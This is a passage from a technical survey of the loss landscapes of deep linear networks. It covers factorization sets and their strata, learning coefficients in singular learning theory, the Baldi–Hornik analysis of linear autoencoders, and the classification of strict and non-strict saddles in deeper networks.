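The largest part has dimension 5, one more than the set of factorizations of an invertible B. Specifying a W_1 of rank 1 takes three numbers. Its columns all lie on one line, which W_2 must send to zero, so both rows of W_2 are multiples of one fixed row. Choosing those multiples takes two more numbers.

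No single orbit can fill this five-dimensional part, because the 2-by-2 matrices G have only four dimensions, and the orbits here have only three. Replacing W_1 by GW_1 leaves the common direction of its rows unchanged, and replacing W_2 by W_2G⁻¹ leaves the common direction of its columns unchanged. Both directions can vary freely, so this part is a two-parameter family of three-dimensional orbits. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work with finitely many orbits because they use a larger group, which also changes the bases of the input and output. That group keeps a zero product at zero, and its orbits are the six rows of the table.

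The six parts form three overlapping sheets, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list. One contains all pairs with W_2 = 0 and another all pairs with W_1 = 0, and both have dimension 4. The third, of dimension 5, contains all pairs of singular matrices with product zero. The sheet with W_2 = 0 meets the five-dimensional sheet wherever W_1 is singular. If W_1 has rank 1 at such a point, the weights can move to make W_1 invertible or W_2 nonzero, but not both, because the product would no longer be zero. All three sheets meet at the origin.

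Adding one hidden unit removes the extra dimension. For B = 0, the set has two sheets of dimension 8 with widths 2-3-2 and a single sheet of dimension 12 with widths 2-4-2. Both dimensions are the same as for an invertible B. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that for B = 0 the codimension, the number of weights minus the dimension, does not depend on the order of the widths. For example, a 2-3-2 network has 12 weights and a 2-2-3 network has 10, but the codimension is 4 for both. They did not expect this result, because reordering the widths can change the number of sheets. Their proof uses tools from topology.

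### Strata

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya divide every factorization set, including its crossings, into smooth parts called strata. Two weight settings belong to the same stratum if each product of consecutive layers has the same rank in both. With two layers, the ranks to compare are those of W_1, W_2 and B, so the table for B = 0 lists the strata of the 2-2-2 network.

Their smallest example has widths 2-1-1 and fits into three dimensions. W_1 is the row (x, y), W_2 is a single number z, and B = (0, 0). The equations zx = 0 and zy = 0 hold when z = 0 or when x and y are both zero, so the set is a horizontal plane with a vertical line through it. The strata are the plane without the origin, the line without the origin, and the origin.

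Shewchuk and Bhattacharya prove in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* that one stratum lies in the boundary of another if none of its ranks is higher and at least one is lower, and that otherwise it contains no limits of points in the other. The second part is simple to prove, because a small enough change to a matrix can raise its rank but never lower it. In the 2-2-2 example, points with W_2 = 0 are limits of points where both matrices have rank 1 if W_1 has rank 1, but not if W_1 is invertible. For widths 4-6-5 and a B of rank 1, the set lies in a 54-dimensional weight space and has 17 strata, whose dimensions range from 11 to 35.

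The strata matter for training because weights with the same end-to-end matrix can have different gradients. Let B again be the matrix with diagonal (1, 0), and suppose that the target is the identity matrix I, with loss ½‖A − I‖². At W_1 = W_2 = B, the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move. At W_1 = B and W_2 = I, the product and the loss are the same, but the gradient is not zero. The difference lies in how the product responds to small changes. To first order, changing W_1 and W_2 changes the product by

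(change in W_2)·W_1 + W_2·(change in W_1).

If both layers equal B, neither term can affect the bottom right entry, which is the only wrong one. If W_2 is invertible, the second term can produce any change.

A path inside the factorization set connects the two settings. Along it, W_2 has diagonal (1, s), and s increases from 0 to 1. The loss stays constant, but the gradient is nonzero as soon as s is positive. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya began their work hoping to speed up training with such moves, though they say they have not solved that problem. The freedom to change the weights without changing the matrix they compute is also central to the proof for wide networks in the section "Wide hidden layers with any smooth convex loss".

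### The room around the minima

How much of the surrounding weight space has a low loss depends on both the dimension of the factorization set and how steeply the loss rises away from it. For example, x² and x⁴ are both minimized only at 0, but x⁴ is flatter there. For a small ε, x² is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), while x⁴ is below ε on a longer interval, of length 2ε^(1/4).

Let K be the squared error ‖W_L ... W_1 − B‖². Within a bounded region around the minima, the volume of weights with K < ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to zero, apart from a possible power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is called the real log-canonical threshold. Formally, λ is the largest value such that K^(−s) has a finite integral near the minima for every s below λ. A small λ means that a lot of weight space has nearly the lowest loss.

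If K is a sum of e squares of independent coordinates, its minima have codimension e, and λ = e/2. Half the codimension is the highest value that λ can take for any analytic function, and x⁴ shows that it can be lower, since its minimum has codimension 1 and λ = ¼. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that deep linear networks always reach the upper limit:

λ = ½ · (codimension of the factorization set).

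They conclude that deep linear networks are only "mildly singular". The factorization set may have crossings, but the loss rises around it about as fast as its dimension permits. To prove this, they compare their formula for the codimension with a value of λ that Aoyagi had calculated by other means.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates that calculation, which covers a B of any rank r up to the smallest width. Subtract r from every width. Select the ℓ + 1 smallest results, with ℓ chosen so that their sum T is at least ℓ times each selected number and less than ℓ times each of the others. Let Q be the sum of their squares. Round T/ℓ up to a whole number m, and let a = T − (m − 1)ℓ. Then

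λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + T²/(4ℓ) − Q/4.

For widths 2-2-2 and B = 0, the reduced widths are 2, 2 and 2, so ℓ = 2, T = 6, Q = 12, m = 3 and a = 2. This gives λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2, which is half the codimension, 3. If B is invertible, all the reduced widths are zero and only the first term of the formula remains, so λ = 2. If the layers also add constants to their outputs, λ rises by half the number of network outputs.

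The power of log(1/ε) in the volume is θ − 1, where θ = a(ℓ − a) + 1 is called the multiplicity. (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's version of this formula lacks the final 1. It would give zero for an invertible B, which is impossible, because θ is the order of a pole.)

### What the threshold means for Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning does not search for one best weight setting. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all weights, and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. The evidence for a model is the probability that it assigns to the data on average over the prior. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, describes how the evidence behaves when the best weights form a continuous set. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states its central formula. For n examples, the negative logarithm of the evidence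 is

n·(average loss at the best weights) + λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n,

plus a remainder that stays bounded. The loss here is the negative log-probability of an example, and λ goes by the name "learning coefficient".

The term λ log n is the penalty for having to learn the weights from data. A regular model has a single best setting with positive curvature in every direction, and its λ is half the number of its parameters. A model that fits the four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix directly is regular, with λ = 2. A 2-2-2 network can represent the same matrices, but its penalty depends on which matrix generated the data. The last two columns of this table give λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n for n = 10,000.

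| Rank of the true matrix | λ of the network | θ | Cost for the network | Cost for the direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

If the true matrix is zero, the network's complexity penalty is lower by ½ log n, so its evidence is higher by a factor of about √n, or 100 in this example, up to a constant factor. A regular model with as many parameters as the network's eight weights would have λ = 4. The network's λ is smaller because the flat directions of the factorization set add nothing to this penalty.

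The advantage at rank 0 comes from the prior. If the four entries of a matrix are random, the probability that all of them are within δ of zero shrinks like δ⁴. If the eight weights of the network are random instead, the probability that all four entries of the product are within δ of zero shrinks only like δ³, because the weights that compute the zero matrix form a five-dimensional sheet in the eight-dimensional weight space. A smooth prior on the weights therefore favours end-to-end matrices near zero, even if it wasn't chosen for that purpose.

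As layers are added, λ becomes smaller relative to the number of weights. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi calculate that with B = 0 and square layers of width d, the codimension is d(d + 1)/2 for any number of layers greater than d. A network with 20 layers of width 10 has 2,000 weights. Its λ is 50 for an invertible B and 27.5 for B = 0, while a regular model with the same number of weights would have λ = 1,000.

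λ can have different local values at different points of one factorization set. In the 2-2-2 network with B = 0, the local λ is 2 where W_2 = 0 and W_1 is invertible, because K behaves there like a sum of four squares. On the five-dimensional sheet, it is 3/2. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) explains that the smallest local value determines the learning coefficient of the whole model. With enough data, the posterior concentrates near the points with that value because they have the most low-loss weights around them.

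These results assume that n is large, that the data come from a linear map B the network can represent, with Gaussian noise added, and that the prior is positive at the minima. They describe an average over all weights, not the point where gradient descent stops. That point depends on the initial weights, through the conservation laws, and on the step size, through sharpness. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi note that their results do not directly bear on training dynamics.

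Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most practical networks, so researchers estimate a local version by sampling weights near a trained solution. They use this estimate to follow how a network's structure develops during training. Aoyagi's formula gives the true value for deep linear networks, so researchers can check estimates against it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi report that the estimator's developers did this. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds further test cases, with an algorithm that finds the exact threshold of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients.

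## One narrow hidden layer with squared error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. When its hidden layer is narrower than the input, it has to compress the data and then reconstruct them. A linear autoencoder, the simplest network with such a bottleneck, compresses with one matrix, W_1, and reconstructs with another, W_2. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that it has no spurious local minima under squared error, the first such result for a deep linear network. Their proof covers any desired outputs, not only copies of the input.

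At the time, simulations suggested that gradient descent rarely gets stuck in bad local minima, but Baldi and Hornik knew of no analytical result to support this. Bourlard and Kamp had worked out the minima of the linear autoencoder a year earlier. Baldi and Hornik extended the analysis to all critical points, as Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) note in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*.

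### Assumptions and result

The network has d inputs, r hidden units and d outputs, with r smaller than d. With A = W_2W_1, the loss is

f(A) = ½‖AX − Y‖².

If the rank of A were unlimited, the best choice would be the least-squares solution A* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The effect of the bottleneck depends on the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ,

which equals (A*X)(A*X)ᵀ. If the least-squares predictions A*X have mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix times the number of examples. Each eigenvector of Σ is a direction in the output space, and its eigenvalue measures how much the predictions vary in that direction. For an autoencoder, Y = X, so A* is the identity matrix and Σ = XXᵀ.

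Baldi and Hornik assume that XXᵀ and Σ are invertible and that Σ has distinct eigenvalues σ_1² > σ_2² > ... > σ_d². These assumptions are mild, since random data satisfy them with probability one.

Under these assumptions, exactly one end-to-end matrix has the lowest attainable loss. It applies the least-squares solution and then projects the result onto the eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues. Every local minimum of F has this end-to-end matrix, and every other critical point is a saddle. Baldi and Hornik also stated, without proof, that the main features also hold for several hidden layers. The section "Many layers with squared error" covers that case.

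### Deriving the critical points

The gradient of f is (A − A*)XXᵀ. By the layer-by-layer formula from the first section, the weights are a critical point when

W_2ᵀ(A − A*)XXᵀ = 0  and  (A − A*)XXᵀW_1ᵀ = 0.

Since XXᵀ is invertible, the equation on the left reduces to W_2ᵀ(A − A*) = 0. The columns of A − A* are therefore perpendicular to the columns of W_2. The columns of A = W_2W_1 are combinations of the columns of W_2, so A must be the orthogonal projection of A* onto the space that those columns span:

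A = PA*,

where P is the matrix of that projection. In other words, W_1 is already the best match for the given W_2. What remains open is the space onto which P projects.

The equation on the right settles this. Multiplying it by W_2ᵀ on the right turns W_1ᵀW_2ᵀ into Aᵀ = A*ᵀP, which gives

(P − I)A*XXᵀA*ᵀP = (P − I)ΣP = 0.

So ΣP = PΣP. The right side is symmetric, so ΣP is symmetric too, which means ΣP = PΣ. When the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, a projection commutes with Σ only if it projects onto a space spanned by eigenvectors of Σ. Conversely, every choice of r eigenvectors gives a critical point.

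Substituting A = PA* into the loss gives

½‖Y‖² − ½(sum of σ_i² over the chosen eigenvectors).

The loss is lowest when the chosen eigenvalues are the r largest. Lejay and colleagues derive the same commutation condition assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible. If eigenvalues repeat, there are more choices of P, because any direction within a shared eigenspace works.

Denoising autoencoders learn to recover clean inputs from noisy ones. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) shows that the critical points of a linear denoising autoencoder with a bottleneck also correspond to subsets of singular components.

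### Why bad minima would be no surprise

The critical points could easily have included bad local minima, because the matrices that a bottleneck network can produce form a non-convex set.

An ellipse shows how such a set can create bad minima. The point (0, ½) lies inside the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1. The nearest point on the ellipse is the top, (0, 1), at distance ½. The bottom, (0, −1), is at distance 1½, but it is also a local minimum, because the distance increases in both directions along the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the top is still the nearest point to (0, ½), but the bottom is the farthest and the distance has no other critical points, so there is no bad minimum. Trager and colleagues use this comparison to explain squared error, for which the matrices of limited rank behave like the circle.

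To apply it, they rewrite the loss as a distance. Let S be the symmetric positive square root of XXᵀ, and let Q = YXᵀS⁻¹. Then

‖AX − Y‖² = ‖AS − Q‖² + a constant.

Multiplying A by the invertible matrix S does not change its rank. Training the network therefore amounts to finding the matrix of rank at most r that is closest to Q. Since QQᵀ = Σ, the numbers σ_i are the singular values of Q.

The singular value decomposition of Q is a sum of rank-1 terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. The u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that keeping only the r terms with the largest singular values σ_i gives the closest matrix to Q of rank r.

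Trager and colleagues prove an extended version that covers all critical points of rank r, for any numbers of inputs and outputs. Let m be the smaller of the two numbers, and suppose the m singular values of Q are positive and distinct. Then the squared distance to Q has exactly (m choose r) critical points among the matrices of rank r, one for each way to keep r of the m terms in the singular value decomposition of Q. Only the critical point that keeps the terms with the r largest singular values is a local minimum.

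The theorem also gives the number of descending directions at each of the others, that is, the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. If the kept terms have the indices i_1 < i_2 < ... < i_r, with index 1 for the largest singular value, the number is

(i_1 − 1) + (i_2 − 2) + ... + (i_r − r).

Each part of this sum counts the dropped terms that are larger than one of the kept terms. With m = 10 and r = 3, for example, there are 120 critical matrices of rank 3. The one with the highest squared error keeps terms 8, 9 and 10 and has 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 descending directions.

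When singular values repeat, several matrices may tie for the lowest loss, but Trager and colleagues show that every local minimum is still global. Equal weighting of the squared errors matters more, because unequal weights on the entries can create bad minima, as the section "A narrow hidden layer with other convex losses" explains.

### Rotating an eigenvector

The reason that only one choice gives a minimum is that any worse choice can turn gradually into a better one. Suppose that P keeps the eigenvector u_j and drops u_i, although σ_i is larger than σ_j. Replace u_j by

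u = cos θ · u_j + sin θ · u_i

and adjust W_1 to match. The loss then changes by

−½(σ_i² − σ_j²) sin²θ.

The error falls steadily as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, at which point u_i has replaced u_j. The rank stays at r throughout, so the network can represent every matrix on the path. Baldi and Hornik used a small rotation of this kind to show that every worse choice is a saddle. Lejay and colleagues combine such rotations into a path that descends to the best matrix of the same rank.

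For example, suppose the network has three inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs, with X = I and Y = diag(2, √2, 1). Then Σ = diag(4, 2, 1) and ½‖Y‖² = 3.5.

| End-to-end matrix | Loss | Descending directions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | global minimum |
| diag(0, √2, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | strict saddle |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | strict saddle |
| zero matrix, with all weights zero | 3.5 | 3 | strict saddle |

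An autoencoder with XXᵀ = diag(4, 2, 1) has the same four critical losses, but each kept entry of its end-to-end matrices is 1, rather than 2, √2 or 1.

At diag(0, √2, 0), the hidden unit transmits the second coordinate and ignores the first, which would be more useful. On a straight line from this matrix to diag(2, 0, 0), every matrix in between has rank 2, which is out of reach for a single hidden unit. A rotation avoids the problem. Let W_2 be the column (sin θ, cos θ, 0) and W_1 the row (2 sin θ, √2 cos θ, 0). The end-to-end matrix then has rank 1 for every θ, and its loss is

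2.5 − sin²θ.

At 45 degrees, for example, both rows of the top left 2-by-2 block of the end-to-end matrix are (1, 1/√2), and the loss is 2. At 90 degrees, the network is at the global minimum, where the loss is 1.5.

The second derivatives confirm that the starting point is a strict saddle. With W_2 = (0, 1, 0) as a column and W_1 = (0, √2, 0) as a row, the Hessian has eigenvalues −0.56, 0, 0.38, 2.62, 3 and 3.56. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to a turn towards the first coordinate, and the zero eigenvalue comes from the rescaling symmetry. The loss increases in the other four directions, including the turn towards the third coordinate.

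With two dimensions and one hidden unit, the whole argument fits into one variable. If Y = diag(2, √2), X = I and W_1 always matches W_2, the loss depends only on the angle φ between the column W_2 and the first axis. It is

½(6 − 4cos²φ − 2sin²φ) = 1 + sin²φ.

A half-turn brings W_2 back to the same line, and over that half-turn the loss has one lowest and one highest point. Kunin and colleagues study the general case in the same way, treating the autoencoder's loss as a function on the set of all r-dimensional subspaces. Removing the freedom in the weights leaves only isolated critical points, one for each choice of r principal directions.

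### Unused hidden units

At the remaining critical points, the end-to-end matrix has rank below r and keeps fewer than r eigenvectors. Under Baldi and Hornik's assumptions, W_2 then also has rank below r, so a suitable rescaling makes one of its columns zero. The corresponding hidden unit then has no effect on the output.

Such a point cannot be a local minimum. The weights into the unused unit can change slightly without affecting the loss. After almost any such change, the unit responds to something that the network still predicts wrongly. The gradient for its outgoing weights is then nonzero, so a small step lowers the loss. Points with lower loss therefore exist arbitrarily close to the original one.

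Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, showed that with one hidden layer every saddle is strict, whatever the rank. He still assumes distinct eigenvalues but allows fewer outputs than inputs and any hidden width. Networks with one hidden layer therefore avoid the plateaus near non-strict saddles that slow down deeper networks, although training can still be slow near a strict saddle whose downward curvature is weak. In the example, this curvature shrinks towards zero as the two largest singular values approach each other.

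Baldi argued in a follow-up paper that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape because they have fewer descending directions. This ordering is exact with one hidden unit, as in the table, but it can fail with more. Suppose Σ has eigenvalues 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the network has two hidden units. Keeping the first and fifth eigenvectors captures a total of 11 and leaves three descending directions. Keeping the second and third captures 7, so the loss is higher, but leaves two descending directions. Swapping a kept eigenvector for one with a larger eigenvalue does always reduce the number of descending directions.

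In practice the saddles seem to cause little trouble. Lejay and colleagues ran gradient descent from random starting weights on networks with 300 inputs, 200 hidden units and 250 outputs, and no run ended at a saddle. After 2,000 steps the end-to-end matrices were close to the form PA*, and the loss was still falling slowly.

Baldi and Hornik also proposed a method that needs no step size. When one layer is fixed, the loss is a convex quadratic function of the other, so ordinary least squares finds the best values in one step. The method alternates between the two layers. Each round multiplies the column space of W_2 by Σ, so the procedure is a form of the power method, a standard algorithm for finding eigenvectors. In the example, if W_2 starts in the direction (1, 1, 1), its direction changes to (4, 2, 1), then (16, 4, 1), then (64, 8, 1), and approaches the first axis. If W_2 starts exactly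 on the second axis, it stays there, at the saddle.

### The minima and the principal components

The best end-to-end matrix is unique if σ_r is larger than σ_(r+1), but its factorization is not. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the top r eigenvectors of Σ. The global minima are then all the pairs

W_2 = UC,  W_1 = C⁻¹UᵀA*,

where C can be any invertible r-by-r matrix. They form a single orbit of the rescaling symmetry, with dimension r² and two connected pieces. In the example with one hidden unit, the minima are W_2 = c(1, 0, 0), as a column, and W_1 = (2/c)(1, 0, 0), for any nonzero number c.

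A tie between σ_r and σ_(r+1) adds minima for a different reason. With Y = diag(2, 2, 1) and one hidden unit, the network can reach its minimum loss of 2.5 with W_2 pointing in any direction in the plane of the first two axes. These directions give different end-to-end matrices, so rescaling cannot turn one into another.

For the autoencoder, the result connects neural networks with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which centred data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These principal directions are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and the coordinates of the data along them are the principal components. At a global minimum, the autoencoder projects its input onto the space spanned by the top r principal directions. Its error on a new input is the input's distance from this space.

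The network recovers the space, but not the individual directions. Take an autoencoder with two hidden units and XXᵀ = diag(4, 2, 1). One global minimum has

```
W_1 = [ 1  0  0 ]     W_2 = [ 1  0 ]
      [ 0  1  0 ]           [ 0  1 ]
                            [ 0  0 ]
```

so each hidden unit carries one principal component. Another has

```
W_1 = [ 1   1  0 ]    W_2 = [ ½   ½ ]
      [ 1  -1  0 ]          [ ½  -½ ]
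                            [ 0   0 ]
```

so one hidden unit carries the sum of the two components and the other their difference. Both networks reconstruct the first two coordinates perfectly and lose the third, with a loss of ½. Squared error alone gives no reason to prefer either of them.

Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a C that looks random. They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to principal components, and why the work seemed evenly spread over the hidden units. Weight decay removes most of the freedom in C, and Kunin and colleagues show that the principal directions then become visible in the weights (see "Squared error with weight decay").

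### Tied weights

The absence of bad minima depends on being able to change the two layers independently. Some autoencoders use the same weights in both layers, with W_2 = W_1ᵀ. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) find in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders* that gradient flow on such a network can get trapped away from the best solution, depending on the starting weights.

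A small example shows how tied weights can create a bad local minimum. Suppose that the only training input is (1, 0) and that the single hidden unit has the weights (a, b), which the network uses for both compression and reconstruction. The loss is

½(1 − a²)² + ½a²b².

The loss is 0 at (a, b) = (1, 0). At (0, 2) it is ½, and it rises by about a² for small changes in a. Changing b alone has no effect, and the loss still rises with small changes in a if b also changes slightly, so (0, 2) is a spurious local minimum. The large weight b does not help with this input, but it makes any increase in a raise the loss, because the hidden unit would then also affect the second output.

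If the layers are untied, the same weights are a saddle point rather than a local minimum. Raising the first compression weight to a small ε and the first reconstruction weight to 4ε changes the loss to ½ − 2ε² + 8ε⁴, which is below ½ when ε is small. XXᵀ is not invertible because the data is missing its second coordinate, but the theorem still applies to the remaining input directions, since weights that act only on the absent ones do not affect the loss.

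## Many layers with squared error

In 1989 Baldi and Hornik conjectured that in linear networks with several hidden layers, the squared error is convex in each weight matrix while the others stay fixed, and that every local minimum is global. The convexity is easy to show because the end-to-end matrix is linear in each of its factors. Baldi and Lu published a proof in 2012 but left the claim about local minima for later work. Kawaguchi proved that claim in 2016.

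His theorem holds for any number of layers and any widths. It assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the network has no more outputs than inputs, and that the matrix Σ from the previous section has distinct eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle.

As in a network with one hidden layer, the end-to-end matrix at a critical point has the form PA*, where A* is the least-squares solution and P projects onto a space spanned by eigenvectors of Σ. But adding layers changes the shape of the loss around these points.

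### Saddles that second derivatives miss

Networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, while those with two or more also have non-strict ones. The simplest example is the point where all weights are zero, but a network that has learned part of its task can also be at a non-strict saddle.

Take a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Let X = I and Y = diag(2, 1), with loss ½‖A − Y‖². Set all three weight matrices to diag(c, 0), where c = 2^(1/3). The end-to-end matrix A is then diag(2, 0). The network fits the first coordinate exactly but always outputs 0 for the second, so its loss is ½.

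One way to start fitting the second coordinate is to raise the bottom right entry of all three layers to a small t. The bottom right entry of the product becomes t³, and the loss becomes ½(1 − t³)². The loss decreases as t increases from 0, but its first nonzero derivative at t = 0 is the third.

The other way is to send the second coordinate through the hidden units that already carry the first. Let x be the top right entry of W_1 and y the bottom left entry of W_3. The detour adds cxy to the bottom right entry of the product, which helps. It also puts the errors c²x and c²y into the two off-diagonal entries. To second order, the loss changes by

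½c⁴(x² + y²) − cxy.

This is never negative, because c⁴ is larger than c. No other small change lowers the loss to second order either, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

Whether the saddle is strict depends on which coordinate the network has learned. If all three layers are diag(0, 1), the network has learned the second coordinate but not the first, which matters more. The same kind of detour then changes the loss by ½(x² + y²) − 2xy, which is negative when x and y are equal and nonzero, so this saddle is strict.

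A zero gradient and a Hessian without negative eigenvalues are therefore not enough to identify a minimum in a deep network. Kawaguchi showed that they are enough when the product of all layers except the first and the last, W_(L−1) ... W_2, has rank equal to the smallest hidden width. At any candidate that does not meet this condition, he changed the layers one after another, without changing the loss, until the ranks were high enough to tell from the second derivatives whether the candidate was a minimum.

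### Reducing the network to one matrix

Within a year, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) gave a simpler proof in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*. They compared the deep network with the problem of minimizing ‖RX − Y‖² over single matrices R of rank at most r, where r is the smallest width of the network. That problem has no spurious local minima, for the reasons given in the previous section. It remains to show that splitting R into layers does not add any.

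Adding layers could create local minima because small changes to the weights do not always produce every nearby product matrix. Suppose a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has the column W_2 = (1, 0) and the row W_1 = (0, 0). The product W_2 W_1 is zero, and small changes to the weights produce only matrices whose columns are nearly parallel to (1, 0). They cannot produce a tiny matrix whose only nonzero entry is in the bottom row, even though that matrix also has rank 1.

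When the end-to-end matrix has the full rank r, this cannot happen, because every nearby matrix of rank at most r is a product of nearby weights. A local minimum of F therefore gives a local minimum of the single-matrix problem. Lu and Kawaguchi use this by first trying to move a deficient local minimum to full rank. With the other layers fixed, the loss is a convex quadratic function of one layer, and its minimizers form a flat set. If that set contains a matrix of full rank, the loss is constant along the straight line from the current layer to that matrix, and all but finitely many points on the line have full rank. Points close enough to the start are still local minima, because they have the same loss and a small neighborhood of each lies inside the region where the original point is minimal. They repeat the move for every layer and then for products of layers, until the end-to-end matrix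 has rank r.

The theorem assumes only that X and Y have full row rank, and no longer requires distinct eigenvalues. Under this assumption, however, the move to full rank is not always possible. Suppose each layer has a single weight, v in the first and w in the second, and there are two training examples with inputs X = (1, 0) and desired outputs Y = (0, 1). The loss is ½(vw)² + ½. The point v = 0, w = 1 is a global minimum, but the first layer has full rank only if v is nonzero, and any such change near this point raises the loss. The theorem still holds in this example because the minimum is global.

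In *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, Zhang (2020) avoids the problem by treating such minima separately. He splits the network at its narrowest layer, so that A = PQ, where Q is the product of the layers up to the split and P is the product of those after it. Laurent and von Brecht had already dealt with wide networks, so the interesting case is a network with a bottleneck. Zhang proves that at a local minimum, either the gradient of f at A is zero, in which case A minimizes f and the local minimum is global, or P and Q both have rank r.

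The proof extends the argument about unused hidden units from the previous section to several layers. If P has rank below r, then for every layer before the split, the later layers map some nonzero output vector to zero. Small changes to the layers before the split can add such vectors to their outputs without affecting A, so the new weights are still a local minimum. But if the gradient of f is not zero, some of these changes pass P information about inputs that the network still predicts wrongly. Adjusting P could then lower the loss, which contradicts the local minimum. The same argument applies to Q with inputs and outputs exchanged.

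The non-strict saddle with three layers diag(c, 0) shows how this works where second derivatives reveal no descent direction. Changing the bottom right entry of W_1 from 0 to ε leaves the product unchanged, because the same entry of W_2 is 0. Changing that entry of W_2 to ε also leaves the product unchanged, because the same entry of W_3 is 0. The gradient for the bottom right entry of W_3 is now nonzero, and raising that entry to a small s lowers the loss from ½ to ½(1 − ε²s)². Since ε and s can be as small as we like, the original point was not a local minimum.

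If P and Q have full rank, changing W_L alone can produce any small change in P, and changing W_1 alone can produce any small change in Q. P and Q therefore form a local minimum of a two-layer network with r hidden units. A deep network has a spurious local minimum only if this two-layer network has one.

The reduction works for every differentiable convex f. For squared error, Zhang combines it with a 2018 result by Zhou and Liang, who had removed all assumptions on the data for networks with one hidden layer. It follows that a deep linear network with squared error has no spurious local minima for any X and Y. The same holds for a network that adds the outputs of several linear chains, because Zhang also reduces that network to two layers.

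Achour and colleagues credit Nouiehed and Razaviyayn with showing that, without assumptions about the data, some architectures have a poor local minimum. This conflicts with Zhang's theorem, which rules out such minima for squared error.

### Telling the saddles apart

Kawaguchi proved that non-strict saddles exist and gave a condition that is sufficient, but not necessary, for a saddle to be strict. For example, the saddle with all three layers equal to diag(0, 1) is strict but violates the condition. Achour and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition under the same assumptions on the data.

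At a critical point, the end-to-end matrix keeps q of the eigenvectors of Σ, where q is its rank. If it keeps the top r eigenvectors, the point is a global minimum. If it drops an eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue than one it keeps, the point is a strict saddle, for the same reason as with one hidden layer. At the remaining critical points, it keeps the top q eigenvectors, with q below r. Whether these points are strict saddles depends on how much spare rank the individual layers have.

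To find out, pick two layers, W_i and W_j with i > j, and compute the ranks of two products:

W_(i−1) ... W_(j+1)  and  W_(j−1) ... W_1 XYᵀ W_L ... W_(i+1).

The first product contains the layers between layers i and j, and the second contains the remaining layers, joined into a loop by the data. If no layers lie between i and j, the first product is the identity matrix. The saddle is strict if both products have rank above q for at least one choice of i and j. Otherwise it is non-strict.

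The test uses pairs of layers because a second-order change to the end-to-end matrix involves two layers at once. Such a change can pick up a missing component only if the component can get into one of the two layers, through everything in between, and out of the other. If every such route is blocked somewhere else, at least three layers have to change together, and the descent does not appear in the Hessian. In particular, a critical point that keeps the top q eigenvectors, with q below r, is a non-strict saddle if three of its layers have rank q.

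The 2-2-2-2 network with Y = diag(2, 1) has critical points of every type.

| W_3 | W_2 | W_1 | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(c, 1) | diag(c, 1) | diag(c, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minimum |
| diag(c, 0) | diag(c, 1) | diag(c, 0) | diag(2, 0) | ½ | strict saddle |
| diag(c, 0) | diag(c, 0) | diag(c, 0) | diag(2, 0) | ½ | non-strict saddle |
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 2 | strict saddle |
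| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2½ | non-strict saddle |

Two of these saddles compute the same matrix, diag(2, 0), and differ only in the bottom right entry of W_2. When that entry is 1, the middle layer already transmits the second coordinate, so only the bottom right entries of the outer layers need to become nonzero. Raising both to t gives the loss ½(1 − t²)², which falls at second order in t. When the entry is 0, the bottom right entries of all three layers need to become nonzero.

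Non-strict saddles can have only r different loss values, one for each q from 0 to r − 1. In the example, these values are 2½ and ½. At each non-strict saddle, the network computes the best matrix of rank q, so a plateau there looks just like the end of training for a narrower network.

Training from small weights tends to pass near such points. Wendin and Altafini describe how the loss typically stays nearly flat for long stretches and drops sharply whenever the network learns a new singular value, starting with the largest. Balanced weights, for which W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1) = W_kW_kᵀ at every hidden layer, are a special case. Gradient flow preserves this balance, and the balance forces all layers to have the same rank at a critical point. Achour and colleagues conclude that with three or more layers, if balanced training can approach a saddle that keeps the top eigenvectors, that saddle is non-strict.

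They also give the first explicit formula for all the global minima. Up to rescalings of the hidden layers, each intermediate layer of a global minimum has the block form

```
[ I    0  ]
[ 0   Z_k ]
```

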